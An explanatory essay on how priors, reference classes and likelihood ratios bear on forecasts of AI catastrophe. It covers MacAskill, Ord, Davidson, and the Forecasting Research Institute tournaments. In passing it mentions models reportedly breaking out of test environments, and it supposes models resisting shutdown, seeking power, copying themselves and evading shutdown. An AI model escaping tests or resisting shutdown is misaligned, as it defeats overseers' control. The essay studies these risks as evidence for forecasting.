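Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a random Scot has a 1 in 54,000 chance of being among the 100 funniest. Similarly, if a trillion trillion people will ever live, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only 100 trillion people will ever live, it is one in 100 million. Hanson's leverage penalty also rests on the idea that very few people can hold a decisive position.

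Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 million. MacAskill says that a clinical trial that barely reaches statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments that AI or engineered diseases make this century pivotal are informal, and he can't see how they could provide a ratio in the millions.

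Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet you believe your eyes when somebody deals one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because it is more likely that we have reasoned badly. People notice the events around them more than those of the distant past or future. He quotes Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," when urging him to conquer the rest of China. The example is awkward for MacAskill because the conquest founded an empire whose system of government lasted some two thousand years.

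MacAskill's hinge claim is also much narrower than a prediction of catastrophe, because it assumes a vast future. If AI kills everyone in 2035, the trillions of later people will never exist and the claim will be false. A very low prior for the claim is therefore no reason to give extinction a very low prior.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, turns this into a mathematical objection. People who call our time pivotal usually do so because they think humanity may soon die out, so they are unsure how many people are still to come. Let N be that number in millions, and let E stand for the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The prior for being among the million most influential is then

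E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

The average of 1/N can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, its average is 505, and 1/505 is 0.2%. But the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 5%, almost all of it from the small population. Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last would raise MacAskill's one in a million trillion by at least thirteen orders of magnitude, to roughly 1 in 77,000. The calculation assumes the 10% risk of extinction, so it can't be used to argue for that risk, but it removes most of the improbability that MacAskill found.

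MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that economic growth is unusually fast. Even at 2% a year, ten thousand years of growth would leave the economy with 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth near the present rate must therefore be a brief phase, and we are living in it. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase, he says, there is at least a 10% chance that we live within the most influential 10,000 years. But that period contains 100 centuries, so the most influential one may not be ours.

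### Ord's reply

Ord objected to a draft of MacAskill's argument because it spread the probability evenly over an enormous future. Some decisive events, such as human extinction or one group permanently fixing its values on civilisation, can happen only once, so an early one rules out any later one. If each century that begins without such an event has the same chance of bringing one, the event is more likely to come in an early century than in any particular later one.

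Nobody knows that chance, but Laplace's rule of succession offers an estimate. You start by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

If you know nothing about boilers except that this one has run for eight days without a fault, the rule gives a 1 in 10 chance that it fails on the ninth. Ord preferred a Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 1 and gives

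1 ÷ (2n + 2)

Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance that the next century is exceptional is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 with the Jeffreys prior. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries. He estimated that about one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts for about a twentieth of history so far. This raises the chance to 1 in 20 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

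In his published chapter, MacAskill calls this proposal a red herring. The answer depends on the starting point, so counting from the first mammals gives a different result from counting from the first computers. The method also gives inconsistent results across several hypotheses. In the original exchange, MacAskill pointed out that it assigns the same chance to a takeover by fascist values, by Kantian values and by any other values, so considering enough of them makes some takeover this century look almost certain. It also predicts that the decisive event should already have happened. Ord conceded this, since Laplace's rule gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without such an event. He thought this counted against his prior but did not quite rule it out.

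Ord's objection to MacAskill's method is at least as serious. Someone who starts by assuming trillions of future people has already assumed that humanity survives this century, so they can't present its survival as a conclusion.

### How much evidence each prior demands

These priors are for different claims, so they do not conflict. But they show how much a person's starting point affects the evidence they will ask for.

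| Claim | What is counted | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-year life meets the most important period (deBoer, corrected) | Years | 1 in 3,000 | About 330 |
| A decisive one-off event comes in the next century (Ord, Jeffreys prior) | Centuries | 1 in 4,000 | About 440 |
| The same event (Ord, Jeffreys prior) | People | 1 in 40 | About 4 |
| A third economic revolution comes within a lifetime (Alexander, corrected) | Technical and economic change | 28% | None, as it is already higher |
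| We are among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people (MacAskill) | People, including future ones | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a prior of 1 in 40 to 34%, a prior of 1 in 3,000 to 0.7%, and a prior of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5 million.

Ord suggested giving each method some weight, since even a modest weight on his prior would raise the combined estimate far above MacAskill's. MacAskill replied that a method implying the decisive event would probably have happened long ago should lose most of its weight, because the event hasn't happened. Ord accepted that this could shrink or remove the increase.

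DeBoer is right to ask for evidence. The feeling that the present is momentous is weak evidence, because other generations have felt the same. Suppose that every pivotal century feels pivotal to the people in it, and that one ordinary century in ten does too. The feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises deBoer's 1 in 3,000 to about 0.3%. If only one ordinary century in a hundred feels pivotal, the probability rises to about 3%. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer later described his point as a gentle suggestion that we should distrust the impulse to think our own time the most important, and none of Alexander's objections applies to that version.

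But a case for AI catastrophe can rest on much more than a feeling, and deBoer hardly considers the other evidence in his 2024 essay. He says people at the time used AI mainly for mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos. Since then, AlphaEvolve has begun to improve algorithms that its developers use to train its own language model, so even a reader who accepts deBoer's prior has a good deal more evidence to weigh.

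MacAskill's views have changed a lot since he wrote about the hinge of history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, he said he now takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In his experience, people who reasoned from the details had predicted covid, solar power and AI progress better than those who expected broad trends to continue. He also said the next decade looks unusual because AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He admitted that his comparison of the two groups was informal and that superforecasters don't share many of his views.

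Strong enough evidence can justify such a change of mind whenever the prior is above zero. Alexander points out that a person has only a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but that you should abandon this figure if you look out of the maternity ward window and see the Hollywood sign. A commenter on deBoer's essay notes that only about one flight in ten million destroys the aircraft, but that a passenger has good reason to be alarmed once a wing has come off. Judging whether anything comparable has happened with AI requires evidence about AI, which counting years or people doesn't provide.

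## Choosing past cases to compare with AI catastrophe

Past events can also supply a starting probability, or base rate, but it depends on the reference class chosen, and AI catastrophe fits several classes with very different records. A sceptic can count prophecies of doom, find that all of them failed, and start near zero, while someone more worried can count societies that met a stronger rival and start above 50%.

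### Failed predictions of the end of the world

People have been setting dates for the end of the world for about two thousand years. The mathematician Michael Stifel calculated that Judgement Day would begin at 8 a.m. on 19 October 1533. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in March 1844, and when he didn't, they moved the date to October. Collectors have found nearly 200 such predictions, all of them wrong.

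Dividing successes by attempts would give the next prediction a 0% chance. That is too confident, because no number of failures proves that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the problem. Ord's calculation about exceptional centuries used a special case of it, for events that have never happened. With s successes in n attempts, the general rule is

probability of success next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

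Laplace's rule of succession adds one success and one failure to the observed count. If none of 200 predictions came true, the next one has a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. A sceptic can treat the warning about AI as the 201st prediction and start from that estimate.

The 0.5% estimate is uncertain. Even if each prediction had a 1.5% chance of coming true, all 200 would fail about one time in twenty. The predictions also aren't independent. The preacher Herbert W. Armstrong named four years and the broadcaster Harold Camping named six dates, so some of the 200 failures repeat the same mistake. If only 100 count as independent, Laplace's rule gives 1%.

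Survivorship is another problem, because nobody could have compiled the list if a prediction of extinction had come true. Suppose each of the 200 dates carried either a 0.1% risk of extinction or a 1% risk. Humanity would survive all of them 82% of the time at the lower risk and 13% of the time at the higher one. For an astronomer on another planet who saw that we were still here, the likelihood ratio would therefore be about six in favour of the lower risk. People on Earth could only have seen the record if they survived, and philosophers disagree about whether their survival is evidence for them too. If it isn't, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the 200 failed predictions can't show that extinction is unlikely.

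Survivorship hardly matters for most of these prophecies. We know the world wasn't close to ending in 1533, because Stifel's sums had no connection with anything that could have ended it. Survivorship is more troubling when the danger was real and we may have been lucky, as with Petrov's false alarm in 1983.

The problem mostly doesn't affect predictions of lesser disasters, though it would affect them more if the disaster killed 90% of people and burned the archives. Unlike human extinction, lesser disasters have also happened. The Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS each killed tens of millions of people. But nobody forecast most of these disasters long in advance, and counting them doesn't show how often forecasts of disaster come true.

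### Whether religious and technical predictions belong together

Nearly all of the failed dates for the end of the world came from scripture, visions or astrology. Whether they are a fair comparison for warnings about AI depends on why they failed. If people predicted the end because they like to imagine it, AI researchers may share that tendency. But if the dates were wrong because methods like adding up generations in the Bible don't work, the failures have little bearing on a prediction made by other means.

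A few predictions used science, or tried to. The astronomer Camille Flammarion reportedly feared that gas from Halley's Comet might end life in 1910. Two writers with scientific training expected an alignment of planets to set off earthquakes in 1982. The most recent prediction to fail came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who extended the curve of world population in 1960 and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. As DeGeurin recounts in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, they thought people would have enough to eat but would "be squeezed to death". The curve fitted well until about 1993, when growth began to fall behind it. On the predicted date, there were about 8.3 billion people, and dozens of countries were worried about low birth rates.

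This curve fitted the data for more than thirty years before it stopped fitting, which is a reason to be cautious about extending curves of AI progress. But a failed extrapolation is a different kind of error from a misread prophecy, so it makes sense to count the two separately.

Counting technical predictions separately can raise the estimate simply because there are fewer of them. Suppose a search found only six technical predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed. Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 8 chance of being right, or 12.5%, compared with 0.5% for the larger group. The rule starts at 50% before any attempts, and six failures don't lower it very far. Neither group contains a success, so the higher figure isn't evidence that scientists make better predictions. Sceptics and worriers can therefore each get the answer they want by widening or narrowing the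 class.

### A famine that didn't come and a poisoning that did

The best-known failed forecast of a civilisational disaster is about food. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich told Americans that events leading to "famine and ecocatastrophe" might soon destroy them. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* quotes the book's most famous claim, that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death".

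Famines with death tolls above 100,000 killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). Relative to population, deaths fell by about 99%.

Ehrlich later replied that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968, and that hunger and malnutrition were killing more than five million children a year. Reason accepts those figures but points out that they are far lower than he forecast. Five million deaths a year is 50 million in a decade, and Ehrlich had predicted hundreds of millions in that time. He had also predicted famines, but his reply counted hunger of every kind. His defence works only if readers forget the original forecast, which was, to its credit, clear enough to be proved wrong.

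A careful reader in 1968 could have doubted Ehrlich's forecast. Predicting another terrible famine was reasonable. Econlib (2014) cites the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, who lists six major famines in the previous 50 years, or about one every eight years. But even 200 million deaths in a decade would have been nearly seven times the toll of the 1960s, so the base rate supported a much smaller claim than Ehrlich's. New varieties of wheat were already spreading in India and Pakistan, partly through the work of Norman Borlaug. Von Foerster, who was just as alarmed about population, had assumed eight years earlier that farmers would keep up with its growth. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says Ehrlich overemphasised population growth at the expense of other factors. It adds that this influenced oppressive policies, so the false alarm itself did harm.

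The warning about leaded petrol is one case for comparison. In 1924 several workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison the public. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades, and it damaged children's brains all over the world.

Two differences between Henderson's warning about lead and Ehrlich's about famine were visible beforehand. First, lead was a known poison that had just killed people, so Henderson needed only to argue that smaller doses would reach many more people, while Ehrlich's prediction required famine to become far deadlier than it had been. Second, people could be expected to do more to prevent famine than lead poisoning, because hungry countries had every reason to grow more food, while drivers couldn't see the lead and the companies profited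 from it.

These two cases suggest what to ask about AI, though two cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule. Companies have admitted that their models broke out of test environments, which resembles the early deaths at the refinery. Going from those escapes to the death of most people still requires a large jump in scale, as Ehrlich's forecast did. The incentives are mixed, because companies want AI that obeys them but also want to build it before their rivals do.

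### Public alarms over new technology

Critics of AI safety often give a single example instead of counting past cases. In 2024 Scott Alexander complained about the argument, roughly, that people once panicked about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and compared it to saying that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

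Alexander's main objection is that anyone can find counterexamples. People panicked about violent video games, but they worried too little about tobacco, OxyContin and leaded petrol. Past false alarms are a useful guide only if someone can show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has. Examples also tell us little if they were picked to support a conclusion. If a supporter of Russia looks for its military advantages and reports that it has good tanks, you learn only that Russia has at least one advantage, which you could have guessed. A needless panic found by someone looking for needless panics is just as uninformative. Even the coffee story is a doubtful example of a false alarm, since kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

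Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander considered this story a useful warning against calling superintelligence impossible until he noticed that it has the same form as the argument about coffee.

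There is a better defence of arguing from false alarms than the one Alexander attacks. Past false alarms may show how reliable such alarms are, even if they are poor evidence about AI itself. If people panic over nearly every new technology, you should expect a panic over AI whether or not it is dangerous, so the panic is very weak evidence of danger. Similarly, if a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, you are right to ignore it after enough false alarms.

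This defence is sound, but like proof of a speaker's bad motive, it only removes the warning's value as evidence. Other evidence of danger still counts. The defence also works best against alarm from people who know little about the technology, such as the kings and sellers of alcohol who objected to coffee. The people alarmed about AI include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent it. A closer comparison might be the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned that it could end civilisation. That danger hasn't gone away, so nobody can yet say whether their warning was right or wrong.

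To get a rate from this class, a historian could draw alarms at random from old newspapers and judge each by a standard fixed in advance. If 15 of 50 turned out to be justified, Laplace's rule would give the next alarm a 31% chance of being justified. But the sample would contain no extinctions, and most of the 15 would be harms like lead poisoning, so the 31% would be the chance of some serious harm. Alarms that people acted on would also be hard to classify. For example, programmers spent years repairing computers before 1 January 2000, and the quiet new year is consistent with both a false alarm and a successful repair.

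### Meeting a more capable rival

People who expect AI to escape human control often compare it with cases where a species or society met a more capable rival, rather than with earlier technologies. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, gives the comparison of AI to a new intelligent species as an example of an analogy. He distinguishes analogies from reference classes because analogies can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities.

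A rough count shows how much the estimate depends on which cases are chosen. Spain conquered the Aztecs and the Incas, and Britain took control of New Zealand from the Māori. All three peoples lost far more than a tenth of their population. Japan and Siam faced Western powers that had better weapons, but kept their independence. With three disasters in five meetings, Laplace's rule puts the chance of disaster in the next meeting at 4 in 7, or 57%. None of the five peoples died out, so the figure for extinction is 1 in 7, or 14%, and nearly all of that comes from the rule's starting assumption.

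I chose those five because they are famous, and a different five could give almost any answer. Cases involving other species look worse at first because every other kind of human has died out, but researchers still argue about how much our ancestors had to do with that, and cattle and dogs are far more numerous than they would be without us. Smallpox also caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and it has no obvious counterpart in AI.

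A more basic problem is that the count begins after a rival has appeared. The Spanish arrived with their own aims, and nobody in Mexico had designed them. The dispute about AI is over whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours and enough power to pursue them. The 57% is therefore at best the chance of disaster if they do have such aims and power.

### Technologies that changed economic growth

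AI could instead belong with the inventions that changed the growth path of the whole economy. Only farming and industry clearly qualify. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, assumes two such changes and, like Alexander in his reply to deBoer, measures their frequency against technological progress instead of calendar years. This gives about a 1 in 130 chance of another in a given year and, at that rate, 7% over a decade and 32% over fifty years.

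Like Alexander's, this estimate rests on only two cases and gives the chance of a transformation, not of a catastrophe. Davidson also warns that perhaps no past invention has had as large an effect as human-level AI would. Estimating the chance of catastrophe also requires a separate estimate of how often such a transformation would kill a large share of people.

### Priors for an event without precedent

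Davidson's larger purpose was to find a sensible prior for an event that has never happened, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived.

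After 64 years of failure to build AGI, Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%. Nobody who knows how long ambitious research takes would accept these early estimates, and a forecast that starts that high remains too high after 64 failures.

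Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year from comparable projects. If that chance is 1 in N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year, in the version he mostly uses, is

1 ÷ (N + n)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A larger N lowers the starting chance and makes the estimate fall more slowly after each failure. With N at 300, 64 years without AGI lower the estimated yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A few decades without success shouldn't much discourage anyone who expected the work to take centuries, so the common argument that AI has been "just around the corner" for decades is weaker than it sounds.

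To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggested about 1 in 300 a year. He thought this the most relevant class. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but he lowered the estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures.
- Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 suggested a ceiling of 1 in 100. He assumed there were ten of them and expected fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, so a high yearly chance for each would predict too many successes.
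- Inventions that transformed work and society suggested a ceiling of 1 in 130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures suggested 1 in 170. This class had the best data, but he thought it the least relevant.

He settled on 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rose to 8% when he counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, and to 15% when he counted computing power, because both were growing fast. After weighting the different versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he reached 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

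The 8% is out of date as a forecast, because Davidson deliberately left out how close AI had come to human ability, and most of the news since 2021 has been about that. The method is still useful because it shows which assumption produces the answer. For example, the 0.5% for the doomsday list came largely from Laplace's starting assumption of 50%. If you had given the first prophet a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the chance after 200 failures would be 1 in 1,200, or 0.08%.

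A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that research has no clear "first trial" and that one year's chance need not be related to the next year's. Davidson accepts that the model of repeated trials is unrealistic. He tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two versions' yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other. This answers part of the objection, but the choice of N is still just as subjective.

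The method is less useful for AI catastrophe itself, because the record is so short that it hardly changes the starting estimate. Suppose you think AI has been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe only since 2023, and you put the chance of one in the first year at 1 in 300. Three years without a catastrophe lower your estimate for the next year to 1 in 303.

### What people mean by "outside view"

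Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, approves of Davidson's four reference classes but objects to how many other things people call "the outside view". In his experience, people use the phrase for extending trends, deferring to surveys, adjusting for a suspected bias, averaging several methods, having a hunch that something is improbable, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He lists one well-known model of AI timelines among both the things people call the outside view and the things they call the inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

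Forecasting from reference classes has earned a good reputation, which people extend to other methods when they call those "the outside view" too. Somebody who says "on the outside view, AI catastrophe is very unlikely" may have counted 200 past cases, or may only mean that the idea sounds weird. Kokotajlo recalls hearing that people *must* use the outside view to think about AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since reference-class forecasting works best with plenty of past cases. He advises people to stop using the phrase and name the specific method they used.

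One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that people also misuse the word "truth", and that thinking about an outside view had often improved his forecasts. He would prefer people to ask what they mean by the term. Another reviewer keeps "outside view" and "inside view" for a broader distinction, between looking for patterns and working out mechanisms. That distinction is real, but a listener can't tell from it how many cases support a claim, so it makes sense to ask for the cases whichever words the speaker uses.

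### Using several classes at once

No single class fits AI catastrophe well enough to use alone.

| Reference class | What is counted | Rate it suggests | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions of the end of the world | Dated predictions | 0.5% for the next one | Most used methods with no link to any real danger, and nobody could record a success |
| Public alarms over new technology | Alarms that proved justified | Unknown | People pick the examples that suit them |
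| Technologies that changed economic growth | Transformations | 32% in fifty years | Only two cases, and neither was a catastrophe |
| Meetings with a more capable rival | Peoples who lost control and over a tenth of their population | 57% for each meeting | Five famous cases, and it assumes AI becomes a rival |

A better procedure, modeled on Davidson's, is to define the event, list the classes of past cases before working out what each implies, and convert every rate into a probability of that event. The forecaster then weights each class by how closely it resembles AI and publishes the weights with the result.

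For an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of people within fifty years, the doomsday record gives a probability of 0.5%, which is probably low because such an event is so much smaller than the end of the world. If one transformation in ten would go this badly, the growth class's 32% becomes about 3%. If there is a 20% chance that AI becomes a rival we can't control, the rival class's 57% becomes about 11%. Nobody has fairly counted the alarms over technology, so that class gets no weight for now.

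Weights of 40% on doomsday predictions, 40% on growth and 20% on rivals give an average of about 4%. A sceptic who puts 80% on doomsday predictions and 10% on each of the other two gets about 2%. Someone who puts 60% on rivals, 30% on growth and 10% on doomsday predictions gets about 8%.

The "one in ten" and the "20%" are guesses about how AI will behave, so the calculation already includes the inside view. The weights are judgements too. Kokotajlo warns that blending methods by intuition is not what the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock recommends, or what forecasting tournaments have shown to work. Writing the guesses down doesn't make them accurate, but it lets a reader who thinks the 20% should be 2% change it and see the rival class's estimate fall from 11% to about 1%. For the same reason, forecasters should report the result as "about 4%, with classes running from 0.5% to 11%",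 together with the weights and the two guesses.

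## Moving from a base rate to a probability of catastrophe

A forecaster who has a base rate still has to ask how the present case differs from past ones, and how far the differences should move the estimate. Pandemics are a good example because the records are long. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander reads the history of natural plagues as implying about a 25% chance of a severe one per century, or 20% by 2100. Medicine and epidemiology are better now than in most of those centuries, so the chance should be lower. Two groups of forecasters made this adjustment in 2022, and the experts arrived at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%.

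A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so the superforecasters in effect divided the odds by six. The experts divided them by about three. Alexander finds both answers reasonable. The two groups disagreed about how much modern medicine helps, but both started from the same history, which kept their estimates close. With AI, people also disagree about the starting point.

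### Same evidence, different conclusions

Suppose Ruth gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and Omar gives it 10%. They then learn something that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by 10:

Ruth: 1 to 99 becomes 10 to 99, or about 9%

Omar: 1 to 9 becomes 10 to 9, or about 53%

Ruth's and Omar's estimates were 9 percentage points apart and are now 43 points apart, although they fully agree about the evidence and neither has made a mistake. Ruth has multiplied her estimate by nine, so Omar would be wrong if he suspected her of ignoring the news. Only much more evidence would bring their estimates close together. With a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, Ruth would reach 91% and Omar 99%.

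People also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose an AI model hacked its way out of a test environment. If Ruth thinks that harmless models would do this nearly as often as dangerous ones, she might give it a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises her probability from 1% to only 1.5%.

Some forecasters adjust by splitting the event into steps. Rose Hadshar's write-up of AI forecasts, produced with the Forecasting Research Institute, includes an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost. If they can, he put the chance of strong incentives to use it at 80%. Given both, he put a 40% chance on safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If that is also true, he gave a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones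 would seek power and do perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. These multiply to about 14%. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, which implies a bit more than a one in three chance that damage on that scale would end in existential catastrophe.

This method lets Ruth point to the 40% and say it should be 5%, but it can also mislead, because long chains produce small numbers almost automatically. Five steps at 50% each give 3%, and people easily forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. For instance, if companies have built dangerous AI and want to use it, regulation has probably been weak, which makes the later steps more likely too.

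### Counting related evidence once

Likelihood ratios can go wrong in the opposite direction. The second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence as known:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

A forecaster might think an AI model has a 50% chance of resisting being switched off in a test if the danger is real, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing the model resist would then multiply the odds of danger by 10. If a second laboratory runs much the same test on the same model, it will probably get the same result whether or not the danger is real, because the first test already suggested how the model behaves. If the chance of a repeat is 95% with the danger and 90% without it, the second result multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Together, the two results raise a 1% prior to about 10%. Counting the second result as another factor of 10 would raise it to about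 50%.

This mistake is easy to make when following the news, because one such result can lead to a company report, many articles and an interview with a worried expert. A test on another company's model, trained differently, would deserve much more weight than any number of articles about the first result.

Reassuring evidence needs the same care. "People have overhyped AI for decades", "earlier forecasts of human-level AI failed" and "researchers keep being disappointed" largely describe the same failures, so they are not three separate reasons for doubt.

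### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether knowledgeable people could persuade each other to agree. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had written.

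The organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. For questions about dates after 2030, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had proposed that March. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

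In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median final forecasts. The experts in its AI rows are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Event | By | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
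| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The largest change Karger described was in the forecasts of extinction by AI. Before any discussion, the AI experts privately put the probability at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, their estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because teammates influenced one another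 and the news was changing too.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* restates a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two perfectly rational people start with identical priors, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on, their probabilities must be the same. Ruth and Omar can go on disagreeing because they started with different priors, and no rule of probability requires them to start with the same ones.

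In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation. People may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and done so more freely on questions so distant that the answer would never embarrass them. As this explanation predicts, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

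The first finding also has an innocent explanation. As Karger himself points out in the interview, if you expect AI to improve exponentially, your forecasts will look ordinary for a few years and then become extreme, because the early part of an exponential curve looks flat. The second finding is harder to excuse, because it means the most worried people misjudged the group they were in.

The format may also be to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the debate too thinly by asking each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and many superforecasters told him that recent AI progress was probably hype. Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

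Hype can explain only part of the gap, though. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The two groups also disagreed about how such AI would affect the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

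### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants who spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Both groups were chosen for their views, so the gap between them doesn't represent the spread among experts in general.

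The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

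The researchers considered four explanations for the gap, including that the participants hadn't listened to each other. But each side could summarise the other's case well, and the median sceptic had put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

Another was that they expected different things to happen by 2030. The researchers looked hard for a question that would settle the disagreement by then. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger reports that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, the same as for Ruth and Omar, and a concerned participant at 25% who gave the finding equal weight would rise to 77%. But the sceptics gave such a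 finding only about a 1% chance. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

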